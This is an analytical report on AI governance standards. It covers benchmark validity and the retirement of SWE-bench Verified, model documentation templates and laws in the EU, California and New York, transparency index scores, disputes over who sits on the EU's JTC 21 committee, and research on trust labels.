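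One way to check the validity of benchmarks is to compare them with each other, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), while tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If an "honesty" benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a mathematics benchmark, the honesty benchmark may mostly measure general capability.

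### SWE-bench Verified and the case for waiting

Even a valid benchmark can become less useful as scores rise. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, in which some tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them in August 2024. At that time, the best result with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 33.2%. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%.

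In February 2026, 18 months after publishing the benchmark, OpenAI stopped using it to measure progress. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found that the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4%) rejected correct solutions. The share of tasks with this flaw is probably lower across the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected difficult tasks, but those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had not solved about 95 tasks, many of which may have been impossible to pass with ordinary good programming.

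OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions, evidence that the material had been in their training data. A higher score could therefore come from better programming, memorized material or answers that happened to fit a faulty test.

This is a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark into an international standard. If SC 42 had begun a standard based on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and worked at the pace of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard would come out in late 2027, well over a year after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Developers would also have had an official reason to keep tuning their models to the benchmark.

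The same history is a reason to standardise the method now. Readers could compare Anthropic's two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 with other companies' results only if they knew how many attempts each company had allowed. OpenAI's score for GPT-4.1 needed a note about the 23 missing tasks. Rules for reporting these choices would have been useful throughout the benchmark's life and would apply equally to its successor.

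Test methods also become outdated, though more slowly. Advice on wording a single question helps little when testing an agent that works for hours, and the network's guide leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents. A compulsory prompt could also make a new model look weaker than it is. Requiring testers to report the prompt, tools, effort setting and number of attempts is therefore safer than prescribing one value for each in a standard. A buyer who needs a direct comparison can set the values in the contract.

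A standard could also require benchmark owners to maintain their benchmarks by publishing corrections, numbering each version, auditing the tasks that the best models fail and announcing when scores no longer separate those models. The network already tells evaluators to watch for this last condition, called saturation. Professional reviewers checked SWE-bench Verified at the start, but the later audit found faults they had missed.

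The hardest conflict is between openness and protection from contamination. Publishing every question and transcript lets outsiders find errors like those in SWE-bench Verified, but later models may then train on the answers. Private questions stay useful for longer, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. NIST keeps the questions private in its programme of blind tests, which according to PYMNTS starts with models that process both images and text. A benchmark owner could also give independent auditors the full set under a confidentiality agreement, publish a sample immediately and release the remaining questions when it retires them.

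## Model documentation as a standard and a legal duty (2025 to 2026)

Outsiders want to know more about a model than its test results. A hospital may ask which patients' records were used to build a triage tool, and a newspaper may ask whether a chatbot's developer used its articles. The model cards of 2018 could include such facts, but developers chose what to disclose. Since 2025, SC 42 has published a common list of information developers could disclose, NIST has drafted templates, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have made some disclosures compulsory.

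### A shared list of what there is to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, came out in November 2025. SC 42 wrote it with JTC 21. It sorts information into four groups, which the table applies to the triage tool. The headings come from the final draft of May 2025.

| Group | Main headings | Example for the triage tool | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Society, environment | Effects on patients and nurses; energy use | Health authority |
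| System | Organisational processes, applicability, technical overview, access to internal elements, quality and performance | The kinds of emergency department it suits | Hospital |
| Model | Use, technical characteristics, data used, functional correctness | How often the model's ratings are right | Auditor |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Share of records from patients over 75 | Researcher studying bias |

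The standard explains what each element means and why it matters to different readers. According to the ISO/IEC introduction, for example, a customer needs to decide whether a system suits the customer's situation, while an auditor needs to check whether it meets requirements. Both may want the triage tool's error rate for elderly patients, but the auditor will also want the test data behind it.

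A company can use the taxonomy without disclosing any particular item. Readers need different information about different systems, so a list that suits a triage tool would be excessive for a spam filter. Some information is secret or private, and the standard has a separate clause on these constraints. SC 42 intended the document as a basis for further standards for particular technologies, industries or regions, and those standards can add obligations to disclose. A health regulator could require "data provenance" for every diagnostic tool, and developers would already have a definition of the term.

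Until someone adds such obligations, a buyer learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "uses ISO/IEC 12792". ISO also charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45-page standard that contains the definitions, a trivial sum for a developer but one that may put off a patients' group.

### NIST's templates

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides forms to fill in for public documents about datasets and models, even if the datasets and models themselves are private. NIST published the draft, NIST AI 300-1, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September.

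The draft has a basic template for datasets, with seven fields, and another for models, with eight. Anyone can extend a template with a "profile", which adds subfields or makes the rules stricter for a particular use. NIST supplies a default profile for each template. The table shows the status of the eight model fields.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
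| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A document that only identifies the model could therefore conform to the basic template. The default profile also requires a short description, but it doesn't require test results or any information about training.

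Even the default profile makes several useful items optional, including confidence intervals, third-party evaluations, and results split by group, which Mitchell and colleagues had made central to the model card. The profile requires a risk analysis for a dataset if people have publicly traced harm to it or to a similar one. It only recommends one for a model with the same history, though it is hard to see why a model should need less scrutiny than its data.

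The templates do more to make documents comparable. A developer that discloses something covered by a field must put it in that field, or refer to it there, and must keep unrelated material out. Readers would know where to look and would easily notice a missing evaluation field. The draft also recommends machine-readable versions, so a buyer could search thousands of models for those with a suitable licence and a documented test. Hugging Face's free-form cards made both comparison and search difficult.

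NIST's 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, recommended completing every field. NIST asked reviewers how strict the templates should be, which fields to require, how to combine the dataset and model forms, and what to include about testing. The 2026 draft made most basic fields optional and moved the detail into profiles. An industry or regulator can write a stricter profile, and a certification scheme can make the recommended fields compulsory, so a buyer should ask which profile a document follows.

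NIST asks reviewers of the new draft whether the status of any field should change, whether neighbouring fields overlap too much and whether completed examples would help. It also asks organisations to try the templates on real datasets and models.

The most important open question is what counts as a model. The draft includes only the architecture and parameters, so it leaves out a filter that blocks dangerous answers, even though a chatbot's users only use the model with that filter in place. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the centre, a digital rights group, asked NIST to cover whole systems more clearly. NIST left systems out because it considers the practice of documenting them less mature. This is a fair reason not to require system fields, but SC 42's taxonomy already names many of them, and NIST could have included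 them as optional fields.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, welcomed the outline's distinction between audiences and wanted the result to be practical and to work for organisations of different sizes.

### Handing a committee a prepared text

NIST's "zero drafts" pilot includes two drafts, one on documentation and one on testing. NIST started the pilot because people wanted AI standards to arrive sooner and to draw on a wider range of expertise. These aims conflict because a committee has to resolve the comments from each additional group.

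NIST therefore collects much of that input beforehand. It chooses a topic, publishes an outline, writes a full draft and revises it after each round of comments. It then submits the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose a project, and SC 42 decides whether to accept it. Dunietz, one of the draft's two authors, says the text enters the process "at an advanced stage".

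The method could shorten the months a working group spends writing its first drafts, but not the 12-week enquiry ballot or the final vote. Other countries can also rewrite any part of the text, and NIST expects to be only one of many participants once SC 42 takes over.

The preparation is not quick either. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025 and took 16 months to publish a full draft on documentation. If SC 42 then took two years, the whole process would be longer than the approved project for ISO/IEC 42001. The clearer benefit is that anyone could comment by email without joining a national committee.

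SC 42 has its own project, ISO/IEC 25623, a "machine learning (ML) model description framework". Judging by its title, it overlaps heavily with NIST's model template. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a registered project without a working draft under formal study. Two unrelated standards for describing the same model would recreate the problem that both are meant to solve. To avoid this, SC 42 could start from the NIST text, or have one project cover the content of a description and the other its format.

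ISO/IEC TS 25571, a more specialised document with an example template for recording the ethical issues of an AI system, was slightly further along, having reached the committee stage.

### What the law asks for

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Article 53 of the AI Act requires them to document each model for the authorities and for "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own systems. The EU's code of practice for these models includes a template for this, the Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's identity, properties, distribution, intended uses, training process and data, and the computation and energy used.

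Providers must meet the duties in Article 53 whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form. Both must still give the same readers the information the Act requires. The Act exempts some open-source models from this documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

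The public cannot demand to see a completed form. Each item is marked for downstream providers, the Commission's AI Office or national authorities. The developer gives downstream providers their items and normally answers requests for more information within 14 days. The AI Office gets its items only on request and must state its purpose and legal basis. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and officials at both must protect trade secrets. A hospital that builds its own triage tool on a language model is a downstream provider, but one that buys a finished tool depends on what the supplier passes on.

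California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a public document instead. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. When they release a frontier model or a substantially changed version of one, they must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

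Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, whereas the original model cards had no legal enforcement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with lawmakers. The amended version largely follows California's law, including the transparency report, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

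Neither state requires its report to cover training data, energy use or error rates in ordinary use. A hospital could read how a developer assessed the risk that its model would help someone build a biological weapon without learning how often the model gets a drug dose wrong.

### Training data in four documents

The table shows how the origin of training data is covered in the documents described above and in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

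| Document | What it asks for or contains | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Headings for the data a model uses and for a dataset's provenance, with no duty to fill them in | Whoever the developer chooses |
| NIST draft, default profile | A recommended field for where the data came from; if there are too many sources to list, the kinds of source and how they got in | Everyone |
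| EU Model Documentation Form | The types of source, such as web crawling, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, and how the developer obtained and selected the data | Downstream providers for the types of source; authorities, on request, for the rest too |
| Claude Opus 4.5 system card | Public web data, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, data from users who agreed, and synthetic data | Everyone |

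The card lists the kinds of source but not the datasets, the licensors or the share each contributed. That would roughly satisfy the NIST field, which allows a general description when a full list is not feasible. It would not help the newspaper find out whether the data includes its articles, or help a researcher find out whether the data includes a benchmark.

Developers of smaller models can describe their data sources more exactly. The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) suggests that actuaries list every internal and external data source. An insurer that predicts claims from a few databases can do this quickly. A developer that uses a web crawl may have millions of sites, too many to list, but it can still name the largest.

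Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires a separate public summary of training content. The Commission's template asks for the top 10% of the web domains a developer scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies list fewer. A large newspaper can check whether its site is listed, but even if it isn't, the developer may have used copies of its articles from other sites or datasets. California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners.

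### How much the leading developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measurement of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computation; 30 on the model itself, including its evaluations and risks; and 36 on its distribution, use and effects. The index is more demanding than the NIST draft on training data, because its criteria include disclosing the five largest sources of each kind, such as public datasets, licensed data and data from users.

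Stanford CRFM researchers asked companies to submit reports on their flagship models, and seven did, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for public information and reviewed everything the agents found. Companies could respond to the findings and improve their disclosures before the researchers settled the scores.

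| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

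The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that 2025 was the first edition with revised indicators, and the team also scored some companies for the first time. But the new companies account for only part of the drop, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by 15.5 points on average. Mistral fell the most, by 37 points, but it had submitted its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher, so part of Mistral's fall may reflect less effort on the index.

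Some companies stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions from training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. It still scored 66 in 2025, up from 25 in 2023.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most companies published evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

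Developers that release their models' weights vary widely in how well they document those models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

A company earns a high score by disclosing a lot, even if some of what it discloses is bad practice. A developer that described poor working conditions for its data labellers would score better on that indicator than one that treated them well but did not disclose it. The index is therefore more useful for finding out which facts are missing than for choosing which model to buy.

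### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

Competition is the most serious reason, because a rival that knew a developer's mix of data and training methods could copy expensive work. xAI made a similar case in December 2025 when it sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz accept the concern in principle and advise developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents. But a developer could call almost anything about its data proprietary, and the draft has no test for such claims.

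The EU form and SB 53 offer two possible replies. The form lets officials see details that competitors cannot, and SB 53 makes developers explain what kind of information they removed. Either is better than withholding information without explanation, because someone can at least question the decision to withhold it. IBM's score also shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose than a developer competing to build the most capable model.

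A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computation and other resources as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it knows where the data came from, but someone using a free chatbot has no such leverage. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

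Legal risk is a less sympathetic reason for companies not to disclose their sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books, and a public list of sources could help other rights holders sue, which is why a company's lawyers would advise against publishing one. The possibility of such lawsuits is also the best argument for disclosure, since authors cannot enforce a right if they can't find out that someone used their work.

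Security and privacy justify withholding some details. A full description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and samples of medical training data could expose patients' private information. Neither concern applies to disclosing how much electricity a training run used, or that a fifth of the records came from people over 75.

Developers also cite the work that documentation takes, particularly when they release new versions every few weeks. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can delay a release, but say it can speed up later ones because staff spend less time looking for information. They recommend recording decisions throughout development instead of reconstructing them at the end. A common template would reduce the work further if regulators accepted it. A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York now has to check one model's documentation against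 several sets of rules.

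## Disputes over who writes standards, and the effect on trust (2024 to 2026)

Some developers that must follow these rules also send staff to the committees that write the supporting standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 and that outsiders cannot see who takes part. The committee's own questionnaire suggests that most of its experts come from outside industry.

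### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 participants through LinkedIn and other websites, counting people who said they took part or whom others named.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
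| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, led by the trade union confederation ETUC, launched in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It didn't give percentages or the number of respondents, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

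Both counts could be accurate, mainly because they may classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies, partly because they do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they represent. In a questionnaire, a self-employed consultant could reasonably answer "independent". Industry would lose its majority if seven of the 24 consultants answered that way, and its share would fall from 55% to 38% if all of them did.

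The counts also cover different people. The Commission told the campaigners that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. If the committee had exactly 300 experts, the researchers missed 157 of them. People who don't work for companies or consultancies would be a majority of the whole committee if they made up at least 86 of those 157.

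Neither the members identified online nor the people who answered the questionnaire are a random sample. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise membership than a civil servant, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online. The questionnaire could be biased in the opposite direction if people who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete, but Euronews (2025) reported the 55% as a share of "the 143 members".

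### From headcount to influence

National bodies, not individual experts, vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the membership of their mirror committees matters more than either count. A few bodies publish their committees' membership. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society holds 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. These figures are stronger evidence than the LinkedIn search because they come from the bodies' own lists.

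A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus, but they all turned out to have the same line manager. Another participant had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. IEEE's bylaws allow its board to merge the votes of a dominant company's affiliates, but this would be hard to do in JTC 21, where each country has already combined its members' views into one position.

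Employees of large companies also hold influential posts. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, and the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position, not an employer's preference, but people with paid time to prepare can shape that position. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 members follow the work and at most five write the standards.

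The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise have little money for this work. They can take part in the drafting but have no vote. The European Commission gives the average annual grants, which cover standards on every subject, not just AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
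| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

The committee's choice of standard is better evidence of influence than its attendance list. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say that large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay. But JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports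 that the working group agreed on the draft unanimously.

The companies therefore did not get the text they reportedly wanted, although they may have benefited from the delay. This shows that a large corporate presence does not guarantee the result companies want, but it is only one case, and most of the other standards are unfinished.

Efforts to speed up the work could reduce participation. Besides allowing JTC 21 to skip a vote, CEN and CENELEC asked it in October 2025 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This favours people whose employers give them time for committee work. Some experts objected, and the chair took their concerns into account in a plan for applying the measures.

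The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. These arguments apply to different parts of writing a standard. The triage tool's maker probably knows best how to measure the tool's error rate for elderly patients, but it has no special authority to decide how far that rate may exceed the rate for younger patients, and it has a financial interest in the decision.

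### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. It asked for publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions and challenges the Commission's January 2025 statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the standards' content or how the bodies produced them. In the 2016 James Elliott Construction case, the EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

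In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted responsibility for that monitoring and for checking the finished text, but maintained that drafting is the job of private bodies. It said it had no official data on the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This requirement would exclude every company that sells AI, which is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but naming experts' employers would exclude nobody. IEEE already requires participants to disclose who employs and pays them, and some national bodies publish their members' affiliations.

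CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to disclose who else took part, unless the information is in the official minutes or they have prior consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without these exceptions. They may make little difference in practice, since one participant from a non-profit organisation felt unable even to discuss who was on the committee.

The Commission also opposed the release of minutes and working documents, arguing that they are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. This left open whether the public interest also requires the release of minutes and lists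 of participants, and Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss it.

In a decision on 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The press announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with this part of the decision.

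The decision concerns how the Commission oversaw the process, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private associations such as CEN and CENELEC. It does not settle who dominates JTC 21, and its suggestions are not binding. An anonymous table of experts by type of employer, with consultants in a separate row, would resolve much of the dispute.

### Paying to read a standard

Most standards bodies also charge people to read the finished documents, although IEEE gives away its bias standard. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for its transparency taxonomy, and ten standards at that price would cost 1,810 francs.

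The bodies' main argument for charging is that sales help fund their work. Without that income, governments would have to pay more or the bodies would have to raise membership fees, and higher fees could drive out the small organisations that critics want to include. Opponents of charging mainly argue that people should be able to read the law for free, including standards with legal effects.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, tested this argument in court. They had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys, and the Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release them, because they form part of EU law and there is an overriding public interest in access to it.

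ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court late that year over the release of standards that contain their texts. They have a lot at stake because Europe adopts so many of their documents, and few people will pay for an international standard if the identical European edition is free. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2023 CEN-CENELEC report, according to which 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC.

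Public access to AI standards depends on when they are cited in the Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited there, and that no AI Act standard had yet been cited. By that reasoning, the 2024 ruling has applied to EN 18286 since its citation in October, but does not apply to the drafts on risk management or data, which people would need to read in order to influence them.

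The public enquiry is the only chance to comment on those drafts. ETUC explains that anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can submit comments, even without belonging to the national standards body. By then, the working group has made most of its choices.

### The proposal for a new standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation. The proposal covers standards on all subjects and addresses most of the complaints about AI standards. The table draws on EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

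| Complaint | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Standards arrive late | Clearer deadlines; interim documents that can support conformity; help from other standards organisations on urgent or highly specialised subjects |
| The Commission's fallback is unclear | Clearer rules on when it can use common specifications |
| Large companies dominate | Stronger duties on European and national bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively |
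| The process is closed | New transparency and accountability requirements |
| Readers have to pay | Free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories |

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants an expert centre to steer European standardisation and expects its measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

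Reactions have been mixed. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expects open-source organisations to benefit. But in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a sponsored article, the association SMEunited warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and a builders' federation, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

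As with NIST's zero drafts, it is hard to write standards faster while also involving more people. Interim documents could help by giving companies something to use while the wider debate continues. But if following an interim document already supports a claim of conformity, companies will have less reason to care what the final standard contains.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. It will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards, which companies need before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027.

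### How long five AI standards took

| Standard | Subject | Start | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3198 | Fairness of machine learning | November 2022 | May 2025 | 2 years 6 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 2 months |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for the AI Act | May 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years |
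| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | 2017 | January 2025 | More than 7 years |

The start date is when the project was approved, except for EN 18286, where it is the date of the Commission's first request. For ISO/IEC 42001, the start date is the month by which SC 42 had an approved project.

IEEE produced both the fastest and the slowest of the five standards, so its voting rules cannot explain the difference. The subject may explain part of it, because IEEE 3198 could build on widely used definitions of fairness, while IEEE 7003 had fewer existing methods to draw on.

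EN 18286 took less time than the four-year average the Commission hopes to achieve, but still missed its original deadline. A standard that took four years from the May 2023 request would have arrived in May 2027, about two years after that deadline. Faster drafting will therefore not prevent another delay unless lawmakers also set deadlines that standards bodies can meet.

### Labels and public trust

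Delays and disputes in writing standards could reduce trust in AI. People might lack a mark of quality that would have reassured them, or they might distrust the mark because of who was behind it. Experiments with certification labels provide some evidence on both possibilities.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) combined interviews with 12 people and a census-representative survey of 302. A label increased participants' trust in AI and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased concerns about privacy and data protection more readily than concerns about how well the system worked.

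*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust increased among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Some of those participants may just be more trusting people, but the result suggests that a seal cannot be more credible than its issuer. A dispute over who writes the standards could therefore affect trust among people who hear about it.

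Surveys find stronger support for safeguards, but they record how people expect to feel, not how they react to a product. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a University of Queensland and KPMG survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries, 75% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had assurance mechanisms. These included accuracy monitoring, a code of conduct, an independent ethics board, transparency standards, and certification. Because the 75% figure is for the whole package, it does not show how much a standard or a certificate would add.

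Later surveys focus more on the law. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. In a British survey of 3,513 people, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. If a late standard delays legal protection, as happened with the AI Act, people who want regulation could be disappointed even if they have never heard of JTC 21.

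None of these experiments or surveys measures the effect of delay. Comparing trust before and after a missed deadline would not isolate that effect, because AI products and news about them change at the same time. An experiment could show everyone the same label and vary only what they learn about the history of the standard behind it, such as whether it was finished on time and who wrote it.

More trust can also be harmful. If a label makes nurses less likely to question the triage tool's ratings, but the tool makes as many mistakes as before, more patients could be harmed. A useful experiment would test whether labels help people distinguish good systems from bad ones, not only whether they raise trust.

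### Buyers and regulators

Professional buyers can check more than a label, for example by asking for test results or writing a pass mark into the contract. For them, a late standard mainly means more work and fewer comparable results. A small clinic without that expertise depends more on certificates. Older research on factories certified to ISO 9000 is consistent with this, but it measured growth rather than buyers' confidence.

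Decisions by EU regulators and lawmakers show less confidence that CEN and CENELEC will deliver standards on time. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. In a 2025 consultation notice, the European Commission listed delays in standard-setting among the key barriers in the single market strategy, and its 2026 proposal would let other organisations do some of the standard-setting work.

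These disputes do not show that the Commission distrusts the finished standards. It cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, despite the earlier delays and the Ombudsman's open inquiry. The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because of its content, although the standard had been available since 2023.
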